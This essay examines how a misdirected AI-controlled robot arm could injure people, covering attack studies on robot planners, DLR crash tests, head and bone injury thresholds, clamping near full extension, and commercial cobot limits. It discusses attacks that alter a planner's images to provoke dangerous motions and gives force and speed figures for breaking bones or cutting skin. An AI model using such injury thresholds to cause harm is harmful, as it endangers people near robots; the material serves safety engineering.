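RedVLA supports the argument that better refusals would not prevent every dangerous motion. No model should refuse the request "Put the bowl on the stove", but the knife on the rim made it dangerous. Better refusals would not have prevented Alpha's shifted targets either, because that error arose after the planner had finished.

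Robey and colleagues recommend combining explicit written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages between the instruction and the motors, and training data that shows when an action is unsafe. Robey says robots could once rely on shutting down at predefined limits because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. Barez, a co-author, adds that nobody can predict from factory tests how a model trained on internet data will respond to an unfamiliar object.

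The online essay *open questions in physical ai safety* offers a partial reply by separating "action safety" from "decision safety". Action safety means avoiding collisions and staying within limits on force and joint movement. The essay calls this "well-handled by existing methods, and mostly independent of the model in charge". Decision safety concerns whether an action is right in its context, and is the part that AI models have made new. Kim and colleagues draw the same distinction and add a third kind of safety, which concerns people's intentions and expectations.

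I find the reply mostly convincing for a sudden full extension. A robot hand moving towards someone's face at 2.3 m/s is dangerous whatever the instruction was, and a speed limit can prevent that without information about the scene. The reply is weaker for ANNIE's knife, which could injure someone even if the arm moved slowly and pressed gently. "Well-handled" is also accurate only if someone has switched the limits on and set them low enough. ANNIE, RedVLA and Alpha don't show whether such limits would have held, because none of them tested a misdirected model on a robot with documented safety-rated limits.

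### From attack success to injury

An attack success rate is one factor in a longer chain. In simplified form, the chance of an injury is

$$P(\text{injury}) = P(\text{misdirection}) \times P(\text{dangerous motion}) \times P(\text{contact}) \times P(\text{injury from contact})$$

where each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. ANNIE's 4 out of 10 estimates the second factor, for a case in which the attacker had already altered the images. It contains no information about how often anyone would attack such a robot, or whether the person would step back or an emergency stop would work in time. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends that researchers report the compromise of the planner and its physical consequences separately.

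*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) states that the severity of an injury depends on the mechanics of robot and body together, including the robot's properties, the tissue and the conditions of contact. These experiments mostly leave those quantities out. None of the three main studies reports the speed of the hand or tool at the moment of violation, or how far the arm had extended. RedVLA and Alpha compare contact forces with a threshold, but only in simulation and only for contact with objects. None of the three studies measures force on a human body or a dummy.

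These omissions matter because attacks counted as equally successful can differ greatly in force. Suppose the example arm touches a free forearm in two trials, once at 0.25 m/s and once at 2.3 m/s. Each counts as one successful attack. By the earlier formula, the tissue absorbs about 0.04 joules in the slow trial, which would be a nudge, and 3.5 joules in the fast one, 85 times as much. A study reporting a 10% success rate could therefore describe a much more dangerous robot than one reporting a 90% rate made up entirely of nudges.

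Better simulations would help only partly. *From bits to atoms* (2026) lists wear, slack in the gears, temperature changes and the complicated physics of contact among the reasons a real robot can stray further from its path and hit harder than a simulated one. Sensor noise can also change how often an attack works. In *AttackVLA*, attacks succeeded less often on the real arm than in simulation, so a simulation can overestimate an attack's success rate even when it underestimates the force of impact.

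The attack studies lack measurements of speed and force, and researchers can't collect these measurements on people. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) points out that it is neither ethical nor legal to test systematically how robots might harm humans. DLR's crash tests avoided that problem by using instrumented dummies, and they recorded both speeds and forces.

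## Crash tests of a free blow from a robot arm

Until the mid-2000s, robotics researchers estimated collision injuries mostly by simulation. DLR then drove its LWR III arm into a car crash-test dummy at the test centre of the German automobile club (ADAC). Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger published the first results in *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing* (2007). These tests covered blunt frontal blows but not sharp edges.

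### The dummy and the volunteer

The dummy was a Hybrid III, the standard model for frontal car crashes, with sensors in its head, neck and chest. DLR fixed a blunt 1 kg impactor to the arm and commanded five speeds: 0.2, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m/s. The posture was a compromise between high speed and a large reflected mass, which came to about 4 kg. (A 14 kg arm can appear that light because the parts near its base barely move. A uniform 14 kg rod swinging about one end has a reflected mass of 4.7 kg at its tip.)

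DLR designed the arm, so it is somewhat reassuring that ADAC calculated the injury measures. According to Haddadin and colleagues, all the measures fell in the lowest quarter of the green band, the safest band in Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating.

The arm then struck a human volunteer on the chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 m/s, and on the head at up to 1.5 m/s, without causing injury. (DLR's *Safe Robots* (2007) gives a top speed of 2.5 m/s.) DLR had programmed the arm to continue along its path even after it detected the collision, much as it would if a misdirected planner kept sending commands. The volunteer tests show that the dummy results weren't wildly optimistic. Haddadin and colleagues go too far in calling the volunteer tests "the ultimate proof" of an extremely low injury risk, because they involved only one person, who knew the blow was coming.

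### The Head Injury Criterion

The best-known of ADAC's measures is the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which reduces a recording of the head's acceleration to one number:

$$\text{HIC} = \max_{t_1,\,t_2}\;(t_2 - t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2 - t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}$$

Here $a$ is the acceleration in multiples of gravity (g) and time is in seconds. The score is the largest result from any time window up to a set length, which was 36 milliseconds in DLR's later tests. Because of the exponent, a short, violent jolt scores much higher than a long, gentle push that changes the head's speed by the same amount.

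*The “DLR Crash Report”*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, uses a scale on which a Head Injury Criterion (HIC) of 650 corresponds to a 5% chance of a serious head injury or worse, and 1,000 to a 20% chance. DLR's simulation of the LWR III robot arm hitting a head at 2 m/s gave an HIC of 28.8.

The score is so low mainly because robots are slow compared with cars. If the contact behaves like a simple spring, doubling the speed doubles the acceleration and leaves the duration unchanged, so the HIC grows with the speed to the power of 2.5. In DLR's tests of a much heavier robot, the HIC rose from 135 at 2.9 m/s to 246 at 3.7 m/s, a factor of 1.82, close to the 1.84 expected from this rule. At around 10 m/s, where car crash tests usually begin, the LWR III would score about 1,600, but it cannot move nearly that fast.

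Some earlier robotics papers calculated the HIC with acceleration in metres per second squared instead of g, which inflates it about 300 times and would turn an HIC of 28.8 into more than 8,000.

The HIC mainly measures the risk of brain injury, and car-safety researchers developed it to separate life-threatening crashes from survivable ones. A low score doesn't rule out a broken cheekbone or a split lip. Haddadin and colleagues concluded that it was the wrong measure for most robot accidents, because robot impacts rarely come near its thresholds.

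### Why a much heavier robot hits only a little harder

DLR next tested three KUKA industrial arms weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg. Certified crash tests are expensive, so the team used a mock-up of the dummy's head that reproduced its HIC values and contact forces.

A simple model predicts what should happen. Treat the robot as a mass $M_R$ moving at speed $v$, the head as a mass $M_H$ at rest, and the contact between them as a spring of stiffness $K$. The spring is shortest at the moment when robot and head move at the same speed. By then it has absorbed the energy

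$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{M_R\,M_H}{M_R+M_H}\,v^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,K x^2$$

where $x$ is the compression. The left side is the same expression that gave the energy absorbed by a forearm earlier. The force in a spring is $F = Kx$, so solving for $x$ gives the peak force:

$$F = v\,\sqrt{K\,\frac{M_R\,M_H}{M_R+M_H}}$$

If the robot is far heavier than the head, the fraction approaches $M_H$ and the force approaches $v\sqrt{K M_H}$, which no longer depends on the robot's mass. Dividing the first force by the second gives the share of this maximum that a particular robot reaches:

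$$\xi = \sqrt{\frac{M_R}{M_R+M_H}}$$

Haddadin and colleagues find that a reflected mass of about 17 kg already produces 90% of the maximum, which implies a head of about 4 kg. The same head mass gives these shares for DLR's four robots:

| Robot's weight | Reflected mass in the test | Share of maximum force at equal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 kg (LWR III) | 4 kg | 71% |
| 54 kg | 12 kg | 87% |
| 235 kg | 67 kg | 97% |
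| 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 99.9% |

The largest robot weighs 168 times as much as the LWR III but should hit a free head only 1.4 times as hard at the same speed. Haddadin and colleagues compare a blow from an enormous robot at 2 m/s to running into a wall at the same speed, which is painful but rarely fatal.

The measurements support the model. The 235 kg and 2,350 kg robots produced nearly the same HIC at equal speeds, and later tests with a certified Hybrid III confirmed this. The 54 kg robot produced an even lower HIC than the LWR III because its tool sat on a flange that breaks away under load. Only the flange and impactor, 1.4 kg together, contributed to the impact. For that mass, the formula gives 51% of the maximum, compared with 71% for the LWR III.

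This result offers limited reassurance about lightweight arms, because replacing a two-tonne robot with a 14 kg one running at the same speed reduces the peak force on a free head by less than a third.

### Broken faces and compressed chests

DLR recorded contact forces in the kilonewton range, enough to break some bones in the face. Haddadin and colleagues therefore simulated fractures, using the highest bone stiffness values they found in the literature. For robots so heavy that extra mass would add little force, a speed of 0.5 to 1.0 m/s was enough to break any of the facial and skull bones they considered except the frontal bone, behind the forehead, which withstood blows of up to about 2 m/s.

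The example arm has a smaller reflected mass and can go faster before it breaks a bone, but not at full speed. DLR gives the upper jaw a stiffness of about 100,000 N/m and a breaking force of 660 N. The peak-force formula, again with a 4 kg head, and the HIC scaled from DLR's 28.8 then give:

| Speed | Kinetic energy of the arm | Peak force on the upper jaw | HIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.1 J | 112 N | 0.2 |
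| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 J | 224 N | 0.9 |
| 1.0 m/s | 2.0 J | 447 N | 5 |
| 1.5 m/s | 4.5 J | 671 N | 14 |
| 2.0 m/s | 8.0 J | 894 N | 29 |
| 2.3 m/s | 10.6 J | 1,029 N | 41 |

At just under 1.5 m/s, the force of the blow passes 660 N, which can break a person's jaw. The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) is still a tiny fraction of the 650 limit at that speed, so an engineer who relied on the HIC alone would approve it.

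Slowing the arm from 2 to 0.5 m/s cuts the peak force to a quarter and the kinetic energy to a sixteenth, from 8 J to 0.5 J. To stay within that limit at full extension, the base joint can turn at only 26 degrees a second, compared with its maximum of 120. A sideways movement of 1 m then takes at least two seconds instead of about half a second.

The fracture estimates are deliberately pessimistic. For the forehead, DLR's model predicts a fracture at an impact energy of 10 J, but in drop tests with cadaver heads, fractures were unusual below 50 J. In other experiments, a separate impactor broke the frontal bone at 37 J. Haddadin and colleagues put their margin at about a factor of two. But they warn that cadaver data vary widely and do not apply to children or elderly people, so part of that margin may disappear for a frail person.

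The chest results were the most surprising. In the *Crash Report* tests, the 2,350 kg robot hit the dummy's chest at 4.1 m/s and compressed it to what Haddadin and colleagues call "potentially lethal dimensions", although nothing behind the dummy held it in place. The 235 kg robot's impact at its top speed was also in the highest injury band. At 2 m/s, the larger robot's impact was just above the lowest band.

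The torso is heavy and soft, so it starts moving slowly while the robot keeps pushing the ribs inward. Contact with the torso lasted more than 150 milliseconds, compared with about 5 for the head.

The robot's mass matters more here because the force levels off only when the robot far outweighs the part it hits. If the trunk counts as 40 kg, then by the formula for $\xi$ a robot needs a reflected mass of about 170 kg to reach 90% of the maximum force, and the example arm's 4 kg produces only 30%. The real contact is more complicated than one spring, but this probably explains much of why the LWR III did so little to the dummy's chest.

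A heavy robot can also keep pushing the head after the first blow and bend the neck. Neck forces reached the highest injury band only above 4 m/s. This is fairly weak evidence, since the Hybrid III's neck is much stiffer than a person's. DLR left falls for later research, so these results don't cover a person who is unhurt by the blow but then hits their head on the floor.

### Why detecting the collision didn't help

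DLR tested whether the LWR III's torque-based collision detection, which switches the joints to a soft mode, made blows to the head less severe. In some trials the arm used its normal detection, and in others an acceleration sensor on the impactor triggered the switch directly, which is about as fast as detection can be. The arm could switch modes within one millisecond, but the injury measures were the same as when it didn't react.

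Part of the explanation is that the force peak between the arm and a hard head lasts only 6 to 10 milliseconds. The shock has to travel along the arm and through its slightly flexible joints before the torque sensors register much, and by then the peak has almost passed.

Even with instant detection, the motors could not stop the arm in time. Stopping 4 kg moving at 2 m/s within 3 milliseconds would take an average force of about 2,700 N at the hand. The LWR III can lift roughly its own weight, or about 140 N, so braking would require nearly twenty times that force.

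More flexible joints, which several researchers had proposed, don't solve the problem either. The joints of the LWR III already flex enough to decouple the motors from the outer arm during the blow. When DLR simulated softer joints, the contact force and the HIC barely changed. Very elastic joints can even make the arm more dangerous, because they store energy and can release it to swing the arm faster than its motors alone could.

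Padding does help, because it acts from the first instant of contact. The peak force is proportional to the square root of the contact stiffness, so a covering that makes the contact four times softer halves the force. The padding must be thick enough to allow the extra compression. In the jaw example at 2 m/s, halving the force from 894 to 447 N doubles the total compression from about 9 mm to about 18 mm. Park, Haddadin and colleagues, in *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics*, modelled the stress on the skin under different coverings and found that it rises rapidly once a covering is thin enough to compress fully. They also found that skin stress, like the HIC, stops growing with the robot's mass but still depends on its speed.

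Collision detection can still protect the robot's own joints, whose torque limits the blows exceeded at 1 m/s and above, and it can shorten a longer contact, such as clamping. But in a fast blow to the head, a planner that detects the person's face on impact and immediately orders a stop acts far too late, so a speed limit has to be in force before the arm touches anyone.

### Pain, bruises and cuts

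A blow to a soft body part takes longer to reach its peak force, which gives the robot more time to react. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes a trial in which a 13 kg pendulum struck 37 men aged 19 to 32 on the shoulder muscle and thigh. The speed rose from 0.8 m/s until the man reported pain, up to a maximum of 2 m/s. The force took 28 to 41 milliseconds on average to reach its peak. Stopping the example arm from 2 m/s in 30 milliseconds takes about 270 N, around twice what it can lift, so a quick reaction might soften such a blow a little. DLR's negative result applies to hard contact and shouldn't be assumed to hold for soft parts such as the thigh.

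The men's skin reddened in two cases, both on the thigh, but nobody bruised. Both cases involved a metal wedge with its edge rounded to a 5 mm radius. The wedge also caused pain at a lower force than the other shape, a metal cylinder with a 40 mm radius. But the researchers excluded the hand because its bones might break, and nobody in the trial was over 32.

The contact limits for collaborative robots are based largely on pain, but pain and injury have different thresholds. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues at the Fraunhofer research institute measured injury directly in *A statistical model to predict the occurrence of blunt impact injuries* (2023). They struck 22 volunteers on four places on the hand and arm, increasing the intensity over several weeks until a bruise or swelling appeared. Limits based on pain protected against these injuries in most of the places, but not all.

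Sharp objects make a much bigger difference. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024), Kirschner, Yang and colleagues struck pig feet, as substitutes for human hands, 720 times with aluminium shapes on a pendulum. The pendulum's effective mass was between about 3 and 9 kg, a range that includes the example arm. The feet hung from a second pendulum that could swing away, so these were free impacts. The table shows how often the blow cut the skin. Each range runs between the results for a light and a heavy human arm behind the hand.

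| Shape | All speeds up to 2 m/s | Up to 1 m/s | Up to 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge (90° edge) | 20–32% | 0–8% | 0% |
| Corner (90° point) | 54–63% | 25–32% | 0–17% |
| Metal sheet, 1.5 mm thick | 40–41% | 6% | 0% |

Nineteen blows went deeper and damaged tendon or bone, all at speeds above 1 m/s. Pig skin is between 1 and 6 mm thick, while the skin on the back of a human hand is about 2.3 mm thick, so the percentages may not apply exactly to humans.

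A speed limit of 0.5 m/s prevented nearly all the cuts. This is reassuring for an arm that holds a bracket or a metal panel, but much less so for one that holds the knife from the ANNIE experiments, because a kitchen knife is far sharper than the 90-degree edges of the test shapes.

Real blows often land at an angle. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, reports 107 skin cuts and 7 tendon injuries from 1,080 glancing impacts. The group's 720 earlier perpendicular blows caused 333 cuts. The difference would probably be larger at equal speeds, because every glancing blow was at 1 m/s or faster, while the earlier series included slower ones. Cuts were three times as common at 70 degrees as at 45, though blows at 45 degrees scraped the skin more often.

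Haddadin co-wrote both pig-foot studies and the DLR work, so much of the evidence on free blows comes from one circle of researchers. The Korean trial and the Fraunhofer study are useful partly because other researchers ran them, although neither tested anything as sharp. The perpendicular results are the safer guide for setting a speed limit, since nobody can choose the angle at which a misdirected arm will strike.

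## Crash tests of a person clamped by a nearly straight arm

A speed limit works well when the body part is free to move, because the force of the blow comes from the arm's motion. If the body part is clamped, the motors can keep pushing after the robot's hand has almost stopped, and a nearly straight arm can push outward far harder than a bent one. DLR studied this case in calculations, in simulations and on a crash-test dummy.

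### Why a slow arm can push so hard

Take the simplified arm again, with two equal links of length $l$ and an elbow that falls short of straight by an angle θ. Suppose the hand presses on something directly outward from the shoulder. The force then acts along the line from shoulder to hand, and the elbow sits to one side of that line, at a distance of $l\sin(θ/2)$. Torque is force times distance, so an elbow motor with torque τ can hold an outward force of

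$$F = \frac{τ}{l\,\sin(θ/2)}$$

The same distance determines how fast the hand moves. If the elbow turns at an angular speed $ω$, the hand moves outward at

$$v = l\,\sin(θ/2)\;ω$$

As the arm straightens, the elbow's distance from the line shrinks towards zero, so the speed falls towards zero while the possible force grows without limit. Multiplying the two equations gives $Fv = τω$, the power of the motor, which stays the same throughout. The arm acts as if it kept shifting into a lower gear. Toggle clamps and some rock crushers use this geometry on purpose.

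Suppose each link is 0.5 m long, which leaves 10 cm of the example arm's reach for the wrist and tool, and the elbow motor delivers 100 Nm. That torque is a round figure, but it is plausible because holding a 14 kg load at the end of a horizontal 0.5 m forearm already takes about 69 Nm.

| Elbow bend θ | Hand's distance short of full extension | Outward speed at 120°/s | Outward force at 100 Nm |
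|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 293 mm | 0.74 m/s | 280 N |
| 60° | 134 mm | 0.52 m/s | 400 N |
| 20° | 15 mm | 0.18 m/s | 1,150 N |
| 10° | 4 mm | 0.09 m/s | 2,300 N |
| 5° | 1 mm | 0.05 m/s | 4,600 N |

Between the 20° and 5° rows, the hand advances only 14 mm, but the force it can exert quadruples. The formula doesn't include the arm's weight, so a light arm with strong motors is as dangerous here as a heavy one.

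The shoulder motor adds nothing to these forces, because the line of force passes through its axis. But if friction or the shape of the contact keeps the hand from slipping sideways, the shoulder can add to the outward force, raising it by up to half when the shoulder torque equals the elbow's.

A real arm never reaches infinite force, because force builds only as the arm moves against resistance, and a nearly straight arm has very little travel left. At the stiffness DLR assigns to the upper jaw, 100,000 N/m, the bone must be pushed in 6.6 mm before the force reaches the 660 N that breaks it. If the hand first touches the jaw 5 mm short of full extension, the force peaks at about 500 N when the arm is straight, however strong the motor is. The arm's joints and gears also flex, which uses up some of the travel.

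Kinetic energy is a poor guide to this hazard because the motor keeps adding energy after contact. At 0.25 m/s the example arm carries about 0.1 J, while compressing the jaw 6.6 mm, to its breaking point, takes 2.2 J. If the hand meets the jaw 16 mm short of full extension, the elbow turns less than 5 degrees during that compression, but a torque of 100 Nm at the elbow can do about 8 J of work in that turn.

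### DLR's calculation for the upper jaw

Haddadin and colleagues analysed this hazard for the LWR III in 2009. They imagined a person whose head is against something solid while the arm passes through full extension as it switches from an "elbow up" to an "elbow down" posture. They considered this the most dangerous manoeuvre for the bones of the face and skull. A misdirected planner could cause it with an ordinary command, since the arm can reach many hand positions with its elbow either up or down, and switching between the two can straighten the arm.

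The head moves slowly in this scenario, so acceleration-based measures such as the Head Injury Criterion don't capture the risk of injury. DLR instead compared contact forces with the strength of bone.

For each position of the hand, the team worked out the greatest force that all the joints together could exert in the worst direction. This calculation uses the Jacobian $J$ that links joint speeds to hand speed, because the same matrix also links the force $F$ at the hand to the joint torques $τ$:

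$$τ = J^{T} F$$

Near full extension, the Jacobian $J$ maps large joint speeds to small hand speeds, so small joint torques produce large forces at the hand. DLR compared the arm's maximum force with the resistance of a clamped jaw, varying how far the arm was from full extension when the hand began to compress it. The jaw breaks if its resistance reaches 660 N before the arm reaches its maximum force or full extension.

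In DLR's calculation for a perfectly rigid arm, the danger zone began more than 27 cm before full extension, with the hand about 83 cm from the base. The simplified arm, using only its elbow, doesn't reach 660 N until it is about 5 cm short of full extension. DLR's zone is probably much larger because it assumes the worst combination of maximum torques from every joint, including the shoulder. Closer to full extension, even an unbreakable jaw of the same stiffness couldn't have stopped the arm from straightening.

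Collision detection reduced the zone to about 2 cm. DLR set it to react when the external torque on a joint exceeded 10% of the joint's maximum. (The earlier conference paper by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, gives 5% for the same 2 cm, so the exact threshold is uncertain.)

A small zone remains because the threshold is a torque, and near full extension a small torque produces a large force at the hand. On the simplified arm, 10% of the maximum torque is 10 Nm, which corresponds to 28 N at a bend of 90 degrees, 115 N at 20 degrees and 460 N at 5 degrees. As the arm straightens, the largest force it can exert and the largest force that can go undetected grow by the same factor.

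The 2 cm figure also assumes that the arm detects the contact perfectly and stops instantly. DLR therefore ran a fuller simulation that included the LWR III's flexible joints, which turned at their maximum of 120 degrees a second. The contact-detection threshold was 2% of maximum torque, the lowest the team could then achieve. When the controller detected contact, it moved the arm's target back to a point 50 mm short of full extension.

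In one run, the arm contacted the simulated head 16 mm short of full extension. It had more than enough travel left to break the jaw, but the force stayed below 660 N. The robot's reaction also worked at the last contact position from which a fracture was theoretically possible.

The same kind of detection had made no difference in a free blow to the head, where the force peak lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds. Clamping leaves more time for the arm to react. Starting 16 mm short of full extension, the simplified arm takes about 40 milliseconds to compress the jaw by 6.6 mm, even with the elbow at top speed. The hand also slows as the arm straightens, so it needs less distance to stop.

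### The dummy tests

In the *Crash Report*, Haddadin and colleagues tested whether a real arm would withstand such forces, which a calculation for a rigid arm can't show. They drove an LWR III through full extension against the head and chest of a clamped Hybrid III dummy. No head or chest measurement exceeded its tolerance value.

The chest tests started with the arm at several distances between 20 and 80 mm short of full extension. The greatest chest compression was 11.95 mm, from a start at 75 mm. That is more than twice the compression in the team's earlier free blows with this arm, but still small. In the conference paper's simulations of other clamped impacts, a compression of 31 mm counted as no injury.

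The force peaked at 75 mm because different effects limit it at shorter and longer distances. When the hand starts very close to full extension, the chest compresses by the few remaining centimetres and the arm passes through the straight posture. When it starts more than 80 mm away, the geometry multiplies the torque much less. The joints then reach their maximum torque first, triggering a low-level safety stop that keeps the force from rising further.

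The result differs from the calculation partly because a chest is much softer than a jawbone, so the hand has to travel further to build up the same force. The real arm was also softer than the rigid one in the calculation. A rigid arm that straightened completely from 75 mm short of full reach would push the chest in by 75 mm. The dummy's chest went in by 12 mm, so either the arm stalled before it was straight, or its joints and the dummy's support absorbed most of the movement.

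As a rough example, suppose the arm gives way by 1 mm for every 20 N at the hand, an invented figure. At 660 N it has yielded by 33 mm, in addition to the jaw's 6.6 mm, so the hand would have to meet the jaw at least about 4 cm short of full extension to break it. Flexible joints therefore shrink the danger zone by making contacts nearer full extension harmless to the bone, while collision detection shrinks the zone at its far end.

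The tests are good evidence that this arm would not crush an adult's chest in this way. They are much weaker evidence about the jaw, which was the subject of the calculation. Haddadin and colleagues leave the upper jaw and other facial bones to later tests with special face dummies, so the 2009 tests could not show whether the arm breaks them. The results also don't carry over to an arm that has stiffer joints or lacks a stop that triggers at maximum torque.

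The collision detection used only the robot's own sensors and registered contact with the dummy in every configuration the team tried. Both reactions they tested substantially reduced the force soon after detection, whereas the arm could keep pressing if it didn't react.

### Fast blows with nowhere to go

Slow squeezing isn't the only way to be hurt against a wall. A solid backing also makes a fast blow worse.

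The earlier formula for peak force covers this case. A clamped head cannot move, so it behaves like an infinitely heavy one, and the formula becomes

$$F = v\,\sqrt{K\,M_R}$$

where $K$ is the stiffness of the contact and $M_R$ the robot's reflected mass. Against a free head, the force levelled off once the robot was much heavier than the head. Here it keeps growing with the robot's mass.

DLR simulated clamped impacts at 2 m/s with the four robots from its free-impact tests. After contact, each robot braked at full force. The chest column uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale, on which 0 is no injury and 6 is fatal.

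| Robot's weight | Force on upper jaw | Force on forehead | Chest compression | Chest injury (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 kg (LWR III) | 1.2 kN, fracture | 3.5 kN, no fracture | 14 mm | 0 |
| 54 kg | 2.2 kN, fracture | 6.9 kN, fracture | 31 mm | 0 |
| 235 kg | 5.1 kN, fracture | 16.3 kN, fracture | 66–67 mm | 2 |
| 2,350 kg | 23.6 kN, fracture | 86.3 kN, fracture | 228–245 mm | 6 |

The simple formula gives 1.3, 2.2, 5.2 and 27.3 kN for the jaw, close to DLR's values. It overestimates the force most for the largest robot, probably because contact with such a heavy machine lasts much longer, giving the brakes time to absorb some of the energy. The last row shouldn't be taken literally, because a compression of 228 mm is about the whole depth of an adult chest, and DLR warns that its head model no longer applies once a bone has broken.

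The largest robot should hit a free head only 1.4 times as hard as the LWR III at the same speed, but it hits a clamped jaw about 20 times as hard. A blow from a huge robot is therefore comparable to walking into a wall only if the person has room to move.

Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008) concluded in *The Role of the Robot Mass and Velocity in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that designers should make robots lighter. Lower mass helps in a fast clamped blow, but it does little about a slow push near full extension, where the force comes from the motors.

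DLR considers 1 m/s a safe speed for the LWR III in these clamped impacts because the simulated force on the jaw at that speed was 0.6 kN. The margin below 660 N is small, given how widely bone strength varies. The figure also comes from the crash-test posture and assumes that the robot brakes on contact, so it does not cover a nearly straight arm whose planner keeps commanding it forward.

### A humanoid arm near full extension

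Newer robots have the same geometry. *An Empirical Study of Wrist-Target Construction and Joint-Angle Limits* (Chang, 2026) examines the arms of the Unitree H1-2 humanoid. The work is about retargeting, or converting a person's recorded movements into movements for a robot, and involves no contact with people.

Chang measured how the arm's mobility changed as it stretched, using the smallest singular value of the wrist's Jacobian. This is roughly the wrist speed that a given amount of joint speed produces in the direction where the wrist moves least, which is outward near full extension. The median value fell tenfold, from 0.164 when the arm was below 80% of its full length to 0.016 when it was above 97%.

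Because speed and force trade off, the same figures also show roughly how hard the arm could push. One newton-metre of torque would produce about 6 N at the wrist below 80% extension and about 60 N above 97%. The H1-2 model that Chang used lists a maximum elbow torque of 18 Nm, much less than the 100 Nm in the example above, but even that would produce about 110 N and 1,100 N, respectively. Chang didn't measure these forces, and a real arm would flex before reaching the higher one, but weak motors alone don't make a straight arm harmless.

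The study's recordings also included a realistic example of bad input. When a person reached far, the camera system estimated the distance from their shoulder to their wrist at 72 to 79 cm, although their arm was about 56 cm long. Chang corrected the recordings before using them. A system that passed such estimates straight to a robot could make it fully extend its arm, even without an attacker or a faulty instruction.

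To avoid overstretched targets, Chang rescaled each recording so that the arm never had to extend beyond 88% of its length. In a series of forward reaches, the computed joint angles hit their limits in 10 of 20 repetitions with the original targets and in none with the rescaled ones. But rescaling also moved the wrists away from where the person had put them, so shortening every reach may keep an arm bent and still spoil the task. In a check with 20 cm bars attached to the robot's arms, none of the ten rescaled movements kept the required clearance between the arms, compared with five of ten under a different method.

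### Which limits reduce the force

A speed limit does little against slow clamping. Over the last 29 mm before full extension, the simplified arm moves outward at less than 0.25 m/s even with its elbow at top speed. A 0.25 m/s cap on hand speed therefore has no effect on the outward motion where the force is greatest, and an arm that stays within the cap could still break someone's jaw. According to Haddadin and colleagues, the 2006 edition of ISO 10218, a safety standard for industrial robots, allowed a robot to work with people if it met any one of three conditions, one of which was a hand speed of at most 0.25 m/s.

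Slowing the elbow itself allows more time to react. At 30 degrees a second instead of 120, the 40 milliseconds in the jaw example become 160. The final force is the same if nothing reacts during that time.

Limits on extension and on torque act on the force directly. For the simplified arm, with only the elbow pushing:

| Greatest permitted extension | Greatest force at 100 Nm | Greatest force at 50 Nm | Floor area lost |
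|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 820 N | 410 N | 6% |
| 88% | 420 N | 210 N | 23% |
| 80% | 330 N | 170 N | 36% |

Keeping the arm out of the last few per cent of its reach provides most of the benefit. Lowering the limit from 97% to 88% of full reach halves the force and reduces the floor area the arm can cover by 17% of the area at full reach. Lowering it further to 80% removes about another 13% of that area but reduces the force by only about 90 N.

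The reach a user has to give up depends on the other protections. If the example arm had to stay out of the whole 27 cm zone, it would lose 43% of the circle it can cover. The 80 cm action limit from the screwdriver example would keep it just outside that zone. If collision detection works, the arm needs to avoid only the last 2 cm and loses less than 4% of the circle. Haddadin and colleagues judged that this would not restrict normal applications much. However, an extension limit that depends on collision detection is only as reliable as the detection. It must also apply to the arm's measured posture, because a planner that outputs joint torques can bypass a limit that checks only the planner's targets.

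A torque limit works even if the arm straightens for an unforeseen reason, but it also restricts what the arm can lift. At 50 Nm, the simplified arm could no longer hold 14 kg with its forearm horizontal. Collision detection avoids this trade-off by subtracting the torque the arm's weight and motion should require and reacting only to the remainder. It needs an accurate model of the arm and its load, because a wrongly entered tool weight would make it report a false collision or miss a real one.

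A blade can injure a person at much lower force than a blunt hand. The conference paper by Haddadin and colleagues cites an average of 76.5 N for a knife to penetrate bare skin, and 173.2 N through three layers of typical clothing. At full torque, the simplified arm exceeds both figures in every posture in the first table. With a 10 Nm detection threshold, it could still press with more than 76.5 N over the last 3.5 cm before full extension. A limit that protects a jaw from a rounded gripper may therefore not prevent a knife from penetrating an arm.

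If the robot's only reaction after detection is to brake, the force stops rising but the person may remain trapped, like the man in Michigan whom a stalled robot pinned against a steel pole. DLR's simulated controller instead moved the arm's target back from full extension, which relieved the pressure. This reaction has to run at a control level below the planner, because a planner still set to the original target would otherwise send the arm forward again.

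## Limits on commands and motion in a commercial collaborative arm

DLR programmed its own collision detection and chose its own thresholds, but a workshop that buys an arm gets the maker's safety functions and has to decide how to set them. The UR7e, one of Universal Robots' e-Series collaborative arms, shows what those functions can do when an arm extends by mistake. Universal Robots' *UR7e User Manual* (2026) lists a reach of 850 mm, a weight of 20.7 kg and joint speeds of up to 180 degrees a second. The UR7e is shorter than the example arm but heavier and faster, with a top hand speed of about 4 m/s.

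### The warning about outward motion

Universal Robots marks two regions where the arm can pinch someone. The first covers motion straight toward or away from the base when the wrist is at least 750 mm from it. The second covers motion around the base within 200 mm of it.

The outer region begins at about 88% of the arm's reach, or 97 cm on the example arm. At that point, an arm with two equally long links still has its elbow bent by about 56 degrees, so it doesn't look straight.

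The UR7e has a safety function that limits the force at the tool and the elbow, but Universal Robots lists outward motion as an exception. As the arm stretches out, "the knee-joint effect can give high forces in the radial direction", even at low speed. The same geometry let DLR's slow arm press so hard. Even with the limit set to 150 N, a nearly straight arm may therefore press harder than that.

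This may be because the function, according to Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, continuously calculates how much torque each joint may use without exceeding the force limit. As with DLR's detection threshold, a small torque matters more as the arm straightens. If friction or a wrongly entered tool weight puts the calculation out by 5 Nm on a simplified arm with two 425 mm links, the force error at the hand is 17 N when the elbow is bent at a right angle and 135 N when it is bent 10 degrees from straight.

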